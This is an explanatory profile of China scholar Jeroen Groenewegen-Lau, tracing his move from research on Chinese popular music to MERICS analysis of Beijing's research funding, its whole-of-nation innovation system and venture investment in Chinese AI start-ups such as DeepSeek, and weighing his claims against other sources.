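# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau: career and views on China's science and technology policy

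## Who is Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, and how did he move from Chinese music to technology policy?

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau is a Dutch China scholar who studies how the Chinese state steers science, technology and innovation. He is a Lead Analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, and has written there about Chinese research policy, AI start-ups, quantum technology and biotechnology. He previously studied Chinese popular music. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it at Leiden University, publishing it as Jeroen Groenewegen, and played drums in a Beijing rock band for two years.

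People read him now because governments, companies and universities in Europe and the United States want to know where Chinese technology is ahead, how much of that is due to the state, and whether joint research with China still makes sense. The German research ministry funds a project in which he covers two fields. In June 2025 he testified on Chinese biotechnology before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress.

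Much of this work concerns technological self-reliance, Beijing's aim of no longer depending on foreign suppliers for important technologies. Semiconductors are the usual example. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so a decision in Washington can cut off a Chinese company's supply. Beijing still seeks foreign partners where they are useful, but a European company or university can't be sure how long Beijing will find it useful.

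### Leiden

Groenewegen-Lau studied Chinese at Leiden from September 1998 to March 2005 and first went to China in 2001. He wrote his master's thesis on Tongue, an underground rock band from Xinjiang in China's far west. In 2015 he told China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, that he thought Western researchers read Chinese rock too politically. He said he had picked the most political and critical band he could find to test whether that reading held even for them.

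By his account, it didn't. The members were Han Chinese, with given names that alluded to the Red Army and the revolution. They were less hostile to the mainstream than he had expected, and they also sang about love. One band isn't enough to interpret a whole music scene, and he was talking to a newspaper that had little reason to dwell on dissent. But he had already made the same objection more fully and carefully in his dissertation.

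He began the doctorate in October 2005, on a scholarship from the Hulsewé-Wazniewski Foundation, and defended it on 15 June 2011. In *The Performance of Identity in Chinese Popular Music*, Groenewegen (2011) asks how lyrics, sounds and images "perform" identity. The word comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that people produce gender through repeated acts, which do not express an underlying essence. Groenewegen extends this idea to nationality, ethnicity and class. He also takes the idea of articulation from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, meaning a link between two things that need not have gone together, such as a musical style and a political position. He therefore treats an identity as a position in a network of such links, and analyses a song by tracing the links it makes.

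The introduction illustrates this with three artists, using the pop star Faye Wong as the example for lyrics. In her song "Wrong Number" (2001), a woman keeps telling a caller that he has the wrong person and that he can't even tell her voice from the other woman's. Groenewegen asks which part of the song is Wong's own. The song adapts an English-language one by the Singaporean singer Tanya Chua, a producer rearranged it, and the idea of the phone call most likely came from Wong's regular lyricist. The lyrics keep the singer out of reach, which confirms her public image as cool and distant. Like the caller, the listener hears a voice and imagines the person behind it, and so helps produce the star.

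His example for sound is Second Hand Rose, a rock band whose singer performs in drag make-up. In "The Train's Taking Off", an electric guitar imitates an accordion, and the percussion recalls the "rice sprout songs" of the rural northeast. The band and audience shout together that their lives are about to take off, then ask where to. Groenewegen takes the "we" in these lyrics to be a generation of "cheerful but relatively powerless witnesses of sweeping change". His point is that others can use the same "we" for various political ends.

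On the cover of his 2009 album, the experimental folk musician Xiao He wears a construction worker's helmet, a Red Guard's armband, one girlish stocking and Peking Opera face paint. The costume makes it look as if a person could put together an identity like an outfit.

Groenewegen's music research grew out of a disagreement with earlier scholarship. In 1983 Arnold Perris had written that everyone in the People's Republic knows what a piece of music means, and studies in the 1990s concentrated on rock as rebellion. Groenewegen called the early work of Andrew Jones and Andreas Steen extremely valuable, but he thought a simple opposition between the people and the state was "no longer tenable" and set out to study the positions in between.

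The abstract of *The performance of identity in Chinese popular music* (Groenewegen, 2011) lists the more specific conclusions of its five chapters. Language defines Chinese popular music across Shanghai, Hong Kong, Taipei and Beijing. Differences of genre and the associated class identities matter less than region, gender, generation and marketability. Popular music both repeats and challenges stereotypes such as the passive beauty. Theatrical performance negotiates the boundary between the stage and ordinary life. The last chapter, on how people organise music, treats it as a process of reproduction, variation and selection.

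For his dissertation, he interviewed musicians, sat in on rehearsals and studio recordings, went to concerts, and collected albums and magazines. He spent two months in Hong Kong and Beijing in 2006, six months in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taiwan in 2007, three months in Beijing in 2008, and shorter periods in 2009 and 2010. He interpreted the works and the people who made them but did not study audiences, so the dissertation is stronger on what songs offer listeners than on what listeners did with them. He conceded that Beijing is perhaps overrepresented, since all three of his main artists lived there.

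He also took part in the music scene he described. In 2005 he arranged for six Chinese bands, including Second Hand Rose, to play in Amsterdam. In 2007 he volunteered at the company of a producer who had worked on several of Wong's albums. Xiao He named the 2009 record after the unfinished dissertation and included recordings that Groenewegen had made at a show he organised himself. Groenewegen admitted to "co-producing the world I claim to investigate". Such access reveals details an outsider would miss, but it also makes a researcher somewhat less detached.

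### The state in his music writing

Groenewegen-Lau also wrote about the state's role in pop music. *Transnational Broken Hearts* (Groenewegen, 2011), a review essay on the study of Chinese popular music, draws on research by the media scholar Anthony Fung to describe a bargain between Beijing and the record industry. The state had once produced culture itself and censored the rest. From the late 1980s it negotiated with record companies, mainly from Taiwan and Hong Kong. The companies wanted exposure on state television and at official events such as the ceremonies of the 2008 Olympics, and in return they supplied stars who never went against the state's interests. The Taiwanese singer A-mei breached this bargain in 2000 by singing at the inauguration of Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's first pro-independence president. The Chinese authorities censored her, and she lost a Coca-Cola contract worth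 millions of dollars.

In *Asima, her Pimp and a Melancholic Boss*, an essay on the rock musician Zuoxiao Zuzhou, Groenewegen describes how the record company left half the lyrics out of the first album's booklet and altered words in the rest to get the album past the censors. He points out that almost all the omitted words were sexual, and that censors would almost certainly let them through by the time he was writing. The second album uses charged terms such as communism, petitions and human rights, but he finds no coherent opposing political programme in the songs. He doesn't conclude from this that they are apolitical. Musicians in China and elsewhere often insist that they speak only for themselves, but he calls denying music's social significance "obviously untenable", because music brings people together.

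### Beijing

After the defence he moved to Beijing. He helped organise Sound of the Xity, a yearly music industry conference that began in 2012, and played drums in several bands. At the end of 2012 he joined Second Hand Rose, one of the three acts in his dissertation. His first show with the band sold all 1,600 tickets, and he told China Daily that he had never played before so many people. He also taught Chinese culture to American students in the university district of Wudaokou, using pop songs for much of the material. He stopped playing with the band after two years because it left him no time to write, and described himself as "more adept at thinking and writing".

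In the same interview, he said that festivals and television talent shows were bringing live music to students and their parents, and that the internet was giving obscure bands more exposure. But he thought Chinese bands were held back because China still lacked skilled professionals and companies to support musicians, and a professional music press.

He gave practical advice on the same industry in *Mapping China*, a guide for Dutch artists and music companies published by DutchCulture, which supports Dutch cultural work abroad. He last updated the guide on 30 November 2015. He warned that the days when a band could draw a crowd in China simply for being foreign were long past, and that touring or earning licence income would be almost impossible without a local partner. The guide also contains some modest policy analysis, in a part on contracts, permits and state policy that covers visas,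 censorship, government subsidies and trends in copyright policy.

In 2017 he set up the research portfolio on education, science and innovation at China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing, and he led it until December 2020, according to USCC's *Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau* (2025), the biography that accompanied his testimony. Hinrich Foundation's *Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau*, a shorter biography from a foundation that works on trade, gives the same dates. Both mention his music dissertation without explaining the change of subject. He brought to the job a degree in Chinese and long residence in China, which the commission puts at more than ten years. He had no degree in a natural science or in economics, at least from Leiden, so his authority on technology has to come from his policy work.

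### MERICS and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a German non-profit foundation, founded MERICS in 2013 (Stiftung Mercator, 2024). It was the institute's only funder until 2018, and in 2019 MERICS began to raise money from other public and private bodies as well. MERICS's *Transparency* lists a 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros, of which the foundation supplied 52.6 percent. The foundation has promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028.

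The German government decided in 2024 to add 500,000 euros a year. Several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments paid for particular projects or publications. France and Japan support research through partnerships. The 56 paying members, 32 public and 24 private, contributed about 240,000 euros, or 6 percent of the budget.

The institute advises governments that also help fund it. MERICS says that its clients, partners and members have no influence on its strategic planning or results, and that it does not lobby on specific legislation or accept money from anti-democratic actors. These assurances can't be confirmed from its budget. No single member contributed more than 0.5 percent of the annual budget, so no company could threaten the institute by leaving. Losing the foundation would be more serious, because it provides half of the institute's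 income and MERICS would struggle to replace that quickly.

China sanctioned MERICS on 22 March 2021, in response to sanctions the European Union had imposed that day on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed ten people and four institutions, including MERICS, and accused them of spreading "lies and disinformation". The ministry barred the ten people and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and associated companies and institutions from doing business with China. It named no one from MERICS and didn't explain how listing an institute affects the people who work there.

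MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would carry on with fact-based analysis. Three days after the announcement, 32 directors of European research institutes protested in *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (Aaltola, Ahlström and colleagues, 2021). They described MERICS as the largest European think tank focused on China and warned that such measures would damage their ability to provide well-informed analysis.

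An unofficial Chinese delegation visiting Europe met MERICS and is understood to have discussed rolling back China's sanctions on it, Lo reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*. The visit coincided with news that the EU was extending its own sanctions. In spring 2025 China lifted its sanctions on four members of the European Parliament but kept those on MERICS, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (1 May 2025).

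### His work at the institute

Groenewegen-Lau was writing for MERICS by 16 December 2021, when it published his comment on Chinese intellectual property policy, according to the publication list in MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology*. He therefore joined within a year of giving up the China Policy portfolio. By May 2023 he headed the institute's "Science, Technology and Innovation" project. *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023), published that month, summarises his study with Michael Laha, a former visiting fellow, of how Beijing manages research from laboratory to factory. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024), he considered whether China's socialist system gives it an edge in science. An article on the AI company DeepSeek followed in April 2025, along with work on quantum technology and biotechnology.

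Some of that work is part of the China Tech Observatory, which MERICS (2024) launched on 26 September 2024. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research gave it about 460,000 euros for three years. It follows AI, semiconductors, green technologies, digital connectivity, biotechnology and quantum technology. Antonia Hmaidi leads the project, and Groenewegen-Lau covers biotechnology and quantum technology.

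MERICS's *China Tech Observatory* describes a method that combines close reading of Chinese innovation policy with data on research funding, scientific papers, patents, investment and technology trade. The team planned a dashboard with an assessment of each field, a quarterly newsletter, workshops for China specialists and technologists, and a yearly conference for people who work with Chinese data. The conference is meant to help researchers outside China, who have found it harder in recent years to get information from the country.

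At the launch, the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, called China increasingly "a competitor and systemic rival" in science and presented the project as a way to judge the risks of cooperation. The ministry's purpose doesn't discredit the findings, but it helps explain why the project examines where Europe should still cooperate with China as well as how far China has advanced.

In late December 2025 MERICS still listed Groenewegen-Lau as Head of Program, with Hmaidi as Senior Analyst and Rebecca Arcesati, who works on AI and digital policy, as Lead Analyst. By June 2026 it listed Arcesati and Hmaidi as joint heads of program and him as Lead Analyst, as it still did in August. MERICS gives no reason for the change. His stated fields are still strategic emerging industries, research collaboration and technology transfer.

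## How does he think the Chinese state organises research and innovation?

Groenewegen-Lau thinks Beijing is trying to run research and industry as a single, centrally directed system, and that it has been much more successful with industry than with research. He made this argument in two studies a year apart. The first, with Michael Laha, covers the programmes through which the central government funds research and ranks the places that do it. In the second, he asks whether the state can still concentrate the country's resources on a few technologies, as it did to build nuclear weapons.

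Both studies use the idea of the innovation chain, the sequence from basic research through development to mass production. Beijing wrote the term into a national strategy in 2016. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha argue that the idea became urgent after 2018, when it was clear that the United States could cut Chinese companies off from important technologies. Officials then began to care more about security of supply than about getting ahead in new industries. Decades of decentralisation had also left China with more funds, laboratories and development zones than the central government could steer.

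### Funding, laboratories and zones

Beijing began reforming research funding in 2015 and merged many grant schemes into three. The largest sums go to 16 megaprojects in fields such as AI and aircraft engines, which receive about 50 billion yuan each. The Natural Science Foundation awards about 20,000 small grants a year, mostly for basic research. The National Key R&D Projects fall in between, with about 20 million yuan each over three to five years. They replaced separate programmes for basic research and high technology, and Beijing expects them to lead to products. In many calls for proposals, officials and companies set a technical problem and researchers compete to solve it.

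Using the science ministry's website, Groenewegen-Lau and Laha counted 5,262 key projects launched between 2016 and 2021. The projects span 96 categories, including quantum control, stem cells and cleaner coal, and the two estimate that the number running at any one time is roughly steady. So Beijing cut the number of programmes but not the number of projects, and it still pays for research in nearly every field. The count doesn't show which fields get the most money, because the ministry stopped publishing grant sizes in 2018.

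"State key laboratory" is a central government designation that brings prestige and steady yearly funding, subject to a review every five years. Official statistics listed 533 of these laboratories, which rank just below the 20 national laboratories and research centres. Beijing approved many between 2006 and 2014 and far fewer afterwards. In 2018 it announced a target of 700 by 2020, which it missed. It then began to sort the existing laboratories. Those that could show they served national needs would move into a new class of "national key laboratories", and the others would lose central support.

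Beijing also put more of these laboratories inside companies, including Huawei and ZTE, because company researchers work closer to the market. The authors count 184 company laboratories, about a third of the total, so a chart heading in the study that calls them the majority can be true only of recently founded laboratories.

Beijing keeps this ranking in the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. National laboratories are the pillar of the system and national key laboratories are their main support, according to the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform.

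In development zones, officials offer companies support and special policies. The 173 national high-tech zones produced 13.4 percent of China's GDP in 2021 and host 84 percent of the state key laboratories. In 2020 the central government told them to help master "key and core technologies". It has grouped many of them into 23 larger demonstration zones, and it wants weak zones to merge with strong ones. It approved only five new high-tech zones after January 2018, so the science ministry fell far short of its target of 240 zones by 2020.

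The authors attribute the shortfall to a shift from quantity to quality. But the science ministry went on to plan for 220 zones by 2025, with one in every prefecture-level city, which doesn't look like a policy of fewer and better zones. In their 2023 opinion article for Science|Business, *Why China’s switch to an ‘innovation chain’ matters to research partners*, they themselves called the pause in approvals probably temporary. Cheung (2025) reports in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that responsibility for the zones has since moved from the science ministry to the industry ministry.

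### Robots in Shenyang

The paper uses Shenyang, an old industrial city in the northeast, as a case study for all three instruments. Its leading robot maker, Siasun, grew out of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Siasun's founder, Qu Daokui, often talks of ending China's reliance on imports. In 2017 the company won 17 million yuan from the science ministry for algorithms that help robots predict what people will do. It worked with the institute and several local universities, and reported 18 patents.

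The institute won 17 key projects of its own between 2016 and 2021. It also houses the State Key Laboratory of Robotics, and Qu sits on the laboratory's steering committee. The laboratory used a key-project grant of 24 million yuan to lead work on police drones, and the developers showed a prototype to people from the Ministry of Public Security and the Academy of Military Sciences. The district government is planning a "science and technology city" around the institute, Siasun and dozens of other organisations. The planned city has attracted more than 80 industry projects, valued at 115.6 billion yuan.

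The laboratory also shows how quickly Beijing can change what it asks of scientists. In 2012 evaluators rated it "good" and said its staff should publish more in the leading journals listed in the Science Citation Index. By 2017 it claimed 64 such papers in a year, and evaluators raised its rating to "excellent". Three years later the government turned against the index as a measure and began to reward commercial use instead. The change is still incomplete. In a 2026 speech, which appears in English in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, Xi Jinping told officials to move away faster from judging researchers by papers, titles, degrees and awards.

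Shenyang illustrates well how the money, people and land are combined, but it is much weaker evidence that the arrangement works. The authors give no figures for Siasun's sales or for China's imports of robots, and 18 patents are little indication of whether anyone uses the inventions.

### What he tells European partners

Groenewegen-Lau and Laha expect China to remain an attractive partner for some time, because its researchers produce so much and their work is improving, and they don't tell Europeans to stop working with it. But a key project can pay for basic research and product development together, so a European who joins for the science may unintentionally transfer technology. Chinese partners are also under growing pressure to serve technological self-reliance, whatever they want from the cooperation. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha expect collaboration to become "more political, limited,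 and transactional".

They warn Europeans to watch the shifting priorities of the funding programmes, laboratories and zones, but do not specify which fields to avoid or which contract terms to insist on.

In his 2024 study Groenewegen-Lau was more pessimistic about foreign companies. He thought some could still persuade local officials of their value, especially if they worked closely with local suppliers and researchers. But Beijing foresaw only a limited role for them in the long run, and he advised Western governments and companies to plan for reducing their own risks. Beijing takes a similarly mixed approach in the 15th Five-Year Plan, promising to open more research programmes and large facilities to foreign scientists and also to secure its own supply of instruments, journals and data.

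The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) at the University of California published its own edition of the first study in May 2023, three months after MERICS. Its title page credits support from the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. That support is relevant because the US government is competing with China in these technologies, but Groenewegen-Lau and Laha state their key findings in the same words in both editions and cite Chinese documents that others can check. The IGCC edition misprints the funding for a typical key project as 20 billion yuan, a thousand times too much.

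### The whole-of-nation system

The second study is about the "new-style whole-of-nation system", the current version of the state's effort to direct researchers, companies and officials towards national technology goals. The name recalls the late 1960s and early 1970s, when China developed nuclear weapons and missiles within a few years despite having lost Soviet help. A central commission oversaw that work, and in March 2023 Xi set up a similar body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, with the science ministry as its supporting agency. Unlike Mao, Xi has a large private sector, so Beijing has to persuade companies as well as give them orders.

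Groenewegen-Lau compares China's innovation system to its Olympic programme. Sports officials pay for training and local competitions, select the best athletes and judge the programme by how those athletes do against foreigners. They leave day-to-day work to trusted partners. In technology, exports take the place of medals. Beijing doesn't trust local officials' figures on how good their companies are. Export sales are a test those officials don't control, so companies that sell well abroad get more state support. Beijing also lets Apple and Tesla sell in China under controlled conditions and watches how Chinese competitors do against them.

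The comparison helps explain why Beijing cares so much about exports, but it explains less about innovation. A company can win foreign orders through subsidies and low prices, and exports don't measure research that is still years from a product.

He then looks for signs that the state is concentrating its resources. He would expect a short list of technologies, with one organisation in charge of each. Some earlier megaprojects worked that way. A military research organisation supervised the BeiDou navigation satellites, and a state-owned company supervised the C919 airliner. For the current system he found no authoritative public list. The nearest thing was a set of 35 "stranglehold" technologies, such as lithography machines and operating systems, published in a state-affiliated newspaper in 2018 (he dates it to 2016). Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego,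 and two colleagues had pieced together about 50 priorities from public sources. Groenewegen-Lau thought these were too many, and covered areas too large, for the state to be really concentrating its resources.

He admits that the most important document, the science plan for 2021 to 2035, was never published. It should have given details of the megaprojects. Beijing hasn't published a list of priorities either, but it may have withheld one, as it did the plan. He adds that data on funding, investment, publications and patents also show no clear priorities, which would be stronger evidence if he had presented the data.

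### From zero to one to 100

He sees the main obstacle as what Chinese officials call the "two-layers" problem, the gap between academic research and industry. He describes invention as going from zero to one, and scaling up as going from one to 100. China does well close to zero, where scientists write papers and make early discoveries, and close to 100, where manufacturers mass-produce proven products. It has the most trouble around one, where somebody has to turn an invention into a product that a factory can make. Companies avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job. Many academics see no urgency in closing the gap, as China's legislature complained in October 2023.

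As evidence, he points out that China's share of the world's top-cited papers and patents has grown without a matching rise in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. This is only suggestive, because a property slump or bad investment can also hold productivity down. His list of successes is more persuasive. Chinese companies took over world markets in solar panels, batteries, electric cars, smartphones and drones with ideas and components that others had pioneered.

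Beijing has tried several remedies, including open competitions, alliances between companies and universities, more commercial research institutes and a larger share of patent rights for inventors. Groenewegen-Lau calls the effort piecemeal and slow, because the state is tightening central control at the same time.

He thinks Beijing directs industry much better, and that Chinese policymakers have therefore shifted their attention to it. Official writings put keeping existing leads first, upgrading traditional industries second and whole-of-nation innovation third. Xi wants to keep even low-grade manufacturing and modernise it. China's leverage over other countries comes less from unique technology than from making large volumes quickly and cheaply, so it has reason to keep its factories busy. This slows progress on raising household consumption, cutting carbon emissions and reducing dependence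 on exports.

He predicts from this record that the whole-of-nation system will work best where China can emulate an established technology. His examples are atomic bombs, navigation satellites, space stations and high-speed rail, with lithography as a possible addition. He expects less of the system where private companies have to take the initiative, as they did in solar panels and electric cars. He also doubted that it would spur tech entrepreneurs in fields such as AI.

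The successes he credits to the megaprojects overlap with those he credits to private business more than he allows. He puts Huawei's 5G in the first group and telecommunications equipment in the second. If entrepreneurs deserve most of the credit for solar panels and electric cars, these industries aren't evidence that Beijing is good at directing industry. He never separates the state's contribution from the companies'.

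### How central is the control?

In *Re-engineering the Innovation Chain*, Naughton (2024) describes a more forceful state. His main example is the innovation consortium, a group of companies and research institutes that the government brings together to reach a set engineering goal. One consortium for semiconductor materials has 21 members, including nine state-owned companies and two private ones. Naughton thinks that hundreds of consortia are probably active, and that the state has not intervened in business in a comparable way since the command economy before 1979.

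He also reports that between 2019 and 2023, investment grew by 115 percent in electrical equipment and 79 percent in computer and communications equipment, compared with just under 17 percent overall. These figures don't separate government money from other investment, but they are hard to reconcile with Groenewegen-Lau's remark that investment data show no clear priorities.

But Naughton, too, calls the programme "weakly planned, scattershot, and incremental", because local governments intervene in their own interests. The two men differ mainly over the consequences. Groenewegen-Lau sees a contradiction in trying to concentrate resources on every technology that might matter. Naughton suspects the scattered approach may be useful, since many projects can fail without much damage while others succeed. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently, but both presented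 at the same Berlin conference in 2023, and Naughton cites the MERICS study on the innovation chain.

Later research on the Central Science and Technology Commission makes a hidden list more plausible. According to Cheung, the commission's tasks include choosing the country's strategic research projects. It didn't announce its first meeting, and outsiders learned from a Beijing city report that it had met three times by early 2024. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Xi's former chief of staff, but most other members are unknown. The science minister said in 2024 that the commission had approved several major projects, but Cheung could find only one that the government had made public, on the deep earth and mineral resources.

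Cheung also counts about two dozen central-level consortia led by state-owned companies, in fields such as industrial software and advanced materials. He calls the elite ones "national teams". In early 2024 Groenewegen-Lau found no institutional platforms for such teams, so that part of his finding is now out of date.

The 15th Five-Year Plan also weakens the claim that there is no public list. In EUCLERA's translation, Beijing names integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing as priorities for "decisive breakthroughs". Beijing also promises a national list of critical and emerging technologies. Six fields are far fewer than 50 technologies, though "advanced materials" alone could cover dozens.

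The rest of the plan is as broad as he would have predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) sorts the plan's industrial priorities under 14 headings, which cover pork, fertiliser, high-speed trains and deep space. His MERICS colleagues Grünberg and Davey, in *Four key points to keep in view*, call it a framework "offering something for every policy field" and expect the details to come in later plans for regions and sectors. Until those plans and their budgets are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the six fields get a disproportionate share of the money.

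His view that industry comes first has held up better. The plan covers the modern industrial system before science and technology, and Hofman, in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, identifies that system as the main link between new technology and growth.

Xi's 2026 speech also supports the idea of a two-layers problem. He said that the low rate at which China turns research into products "has long been a prominent problem", and complained of wasted and duplicated research spending (translation by Tracking People's Daily). Patent data give a more favourable picture. *What can Europe learn from China’s critical-tech innovation push?* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, looked for patents that had no similar predecessor and that at least five later patents repeated. It ranked China second to the United States in AI and semiconductors for 2019 to 2023. Chinese innovators took only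 about six months to replicate foreign AI breakthroughs, which fits Groenewegen-Lau's account of a country that is quick to adapt. But Bruegel also found original work in more than 15 sectors, with close ties between companies and universities. The gap between research and products may therefore be narrower in these fields than he suggests, although a patented invention still has to be turned into a product.

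Naughton feared that pressure for quick results would harm basic research, but spending figures don't show that yet. Basic research spending rose from about 250.1 billion yuan in 2024 to 277.8 billion in 2025, and passed 7 percent of all research spending for the first time, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Strong Country in Sci-tech Construction Enters Fast Lane* (2026). These figures don't measure how freely scientists can use the money.

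His prediction about emulation needs a qualification. An existing technology gives the state a clear target, but some have proved much harder to emulate than a satellite network or a high-speed railway. Cheung reports a 2023 assessment that in 2030 China would still trail the world's leaders in integrated circuits, industrial software and aircraft engines. Foreign companies have made all three for decades, and China even has a megaproject for aircraft engines.

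## What does he say about China's AI start-ups, and has it held up?

At the end of his 2024 study, Groenewegen-Lau proposed judging China's whole-of-nation system by whether it could spur innovation in "future industries" such as AI, many of which depend on companies' initiative. He wrote, "So far, that looks unlikely." The Central Science and Technology Commission had devoted its first policy to these industries. Beijing was asking military organisations, old research laboratories, state-owned companies and public banks to nurture start-ups, and he considered these the most conservative organisations it could have picked.

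In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released an AI model called R1. It performed about as well as far more expensive models, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply for a short time. Groenewegen-Lau responded with *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*, which Science|Business published on 3 April 2025.

### Less money and fewer unicorns

The article is mostly about venture capital, which is private investment in young companies in exchange for shares. He cites figures from Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, showing that venture investment in China had been falling since 2021 and dropped another 32 percent in 2024, to $33 billion. European companies received $51 billion that year and American companies $178 billion. In 2020, China's venture capital market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's.

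He also reports that by 2024 China was producing about two new unicorns (start-ups valued at one billion US dollars or more) a month, 40 percent of the American rate. He gives no earlier rate, so readers can't tell how steep the decline was, but Xi Jinping asked in 2024 why there were fewer new unicorns, and people replied online that he was the reason.

These figures are less consistent with each other than the article suggests. China was still producing unicorns at twice Europe's rate with a third less venture capital, so the amount of venture capital is a poor guide to how many large companies a country will produce.

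He mainly blames the retreat of foreign investors. They had given the first Chinese internet companies money and advice on how to grow, and expected to sell their shares at a profit when those companies listed in the United States. Since about 2020 Beijing has insisted on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies, which in effect ended the ride-hailing firm Didi's US listing in 2021. In 2025 Washington banned American venture investors from investing in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

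The American ban came too late to explain a fall that began in 2021. US venture investment had already dropped from 14.4 billion dollars in 2018 to 1.3 billion in 2022, according to the MERICS report *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025). Part of the fall was worldwide. Global investment dropped from about 751 billion dollars in 2021 to about 397 billion in 2024, based on the sum of the quarterly totals in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). But global investment grew by about a tenth in 2024, while investment in China fell by a third on Crunchbase's figures, so China had problems of its own.

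Beijing wanted its banks, sovereign wealth funds and state-owned companies to fill the gap, and in 2025 it pledged one trillion yuan for a new fund for emerging and future industries. Groenewegen-Lau expected this to make matters worse. He thinks government guidance funds, which are state-backed and meant to steer money into favoured industries, follow political considerations and often fail to advance innovation, but he gives no figures on their results. He advised Beijing to "dial down its techno-nationalism" and return to the more international investment climate of earlier decades. He saw no reason to expect that it would, and predicted that the number of tech unicorns would keep falling.

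### Why he counts DeepSeek on his side

DeepSeek got most of its money from the hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had set up. Groenewegen-Lau treats it as one of the "six little dragons", a group of Hangzhou start-ups that also includes the robot makers Unitree and DeepRobotics. He accepts that all six benefited from China's innovation policies, but says that none emerged through state procurement or guidance funds. He therefore credits their success to private enterprise, which he thinks Beijing is squeezing.

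That is a good answer to anyone who thinks state planners produced DeepSeek, but a less convincing defence of his claim that the start-up scene is weakening. Six successful private companies in one city are some evidence that entrepreneurs can still do well under Xi. If he treats each such company as an exception, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

DeepSeek is also a poor test of whether start-ups can find investors. Liang could pay for it himself and refused outside money for years, according to Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.

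Chang and colleagues give the state more credit. The Hangzhou government offered start-ups financial support and other incentives. Local governments elsewhere issued vouchers that typically covered 20 to 50 percent of the cost of computing power, and Shenzhen, the most generous, set aside up to 500 million yuan a year. Chinese and American rules also kept foreign models out, which protected developers' home market. The state helped AI entrepreneurs without owning their companies or choosing their projects. Groenewegen-Lau's 2024 forecast took little account of this kind of support.

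### Who pays for Chinese AI?

The article claims that the state is displacing private investors and that innovation will suffer as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because state money could replace private money without harming innovation.

His funding figures cover all industries, and AI was doing much better than the rest. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, by Tng and George (2026) of the data company PitchBook, puts venture investment in Chinese AI at 7.8 billion dollars in 2023, 11 billion in 2024 and 10.5 billion in 2025. It grew by about 40 percent in 2024, when, by his figures, the whole market shrank by a third, but it was still less than half its 2021 peak of 23.3 billion. So his MERICS colleagues could describe AI funding as "ample" three months after his article without contradicting his numbers.

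Estimates of the whole market differ. Tng and George's figures for AI's share of Chinese venture investment imply a total of about 54 billion dollars in 2024 and roughly the same in 2025. Crunchbase's total for 2024 is much lower, at 33 billion. According to Crunchbase data republished by CryptoRank, Chinese start-up funding was still far below its historical highs at the end of 2025.

Funding then recovered quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 Chinese companies raised 35.1 billion dollars, the most in 18 quarters, according to KPMG. European companies raised 25.6 billion and American ones 144.9 billion. China was ahead of Europe again but had gained little on the United States, raising about a quarter of the American total, compared with about a fifth in 2024. DeepSeek, ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI together raised 14.9 billion of China's total. In October DeepSeek raised about 15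 billion dollars more, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*.

State investors have become much more active. Tng and George count fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, compared with more than 1,200 for venture capital firms. The count of government-linked deals may miss state money that reaches start-ups through private funds. Groenewegen-Lau reports that centrally controlled state-owned companies put 40 percent of their investment into emerging technologies in 2024, five percentage points more than the year before. His figure is less useful here because it measures how these companies divide their own spending, and they could spend more without displacing other investors.

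DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, shows how little money the state may need to gain influence. Lazarus reported in May that the state's semiconductor fund would lead the round, but the final investors listed in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) are mostly private. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state's AI investment fund contributed 1 billion, about 2 percent of the total.

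But the state fund got better terms. According to The Decoder, the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no voting rights and face a five-year lock-up. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

Beijing has also continued to restrict foreign money, as Groenewegen-Lau expected. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 China's top economic planning body told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance. But foreigners had never been the main investors in Chinese AI. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9 to 10 percent of deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, and 7.1 percent in 2025. Their share rose to 21.6 percent in the first months of 2026, shortly before Beijing's order. These figures overstate foreign investment because they include the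 full value of any deal with a foreign participant.

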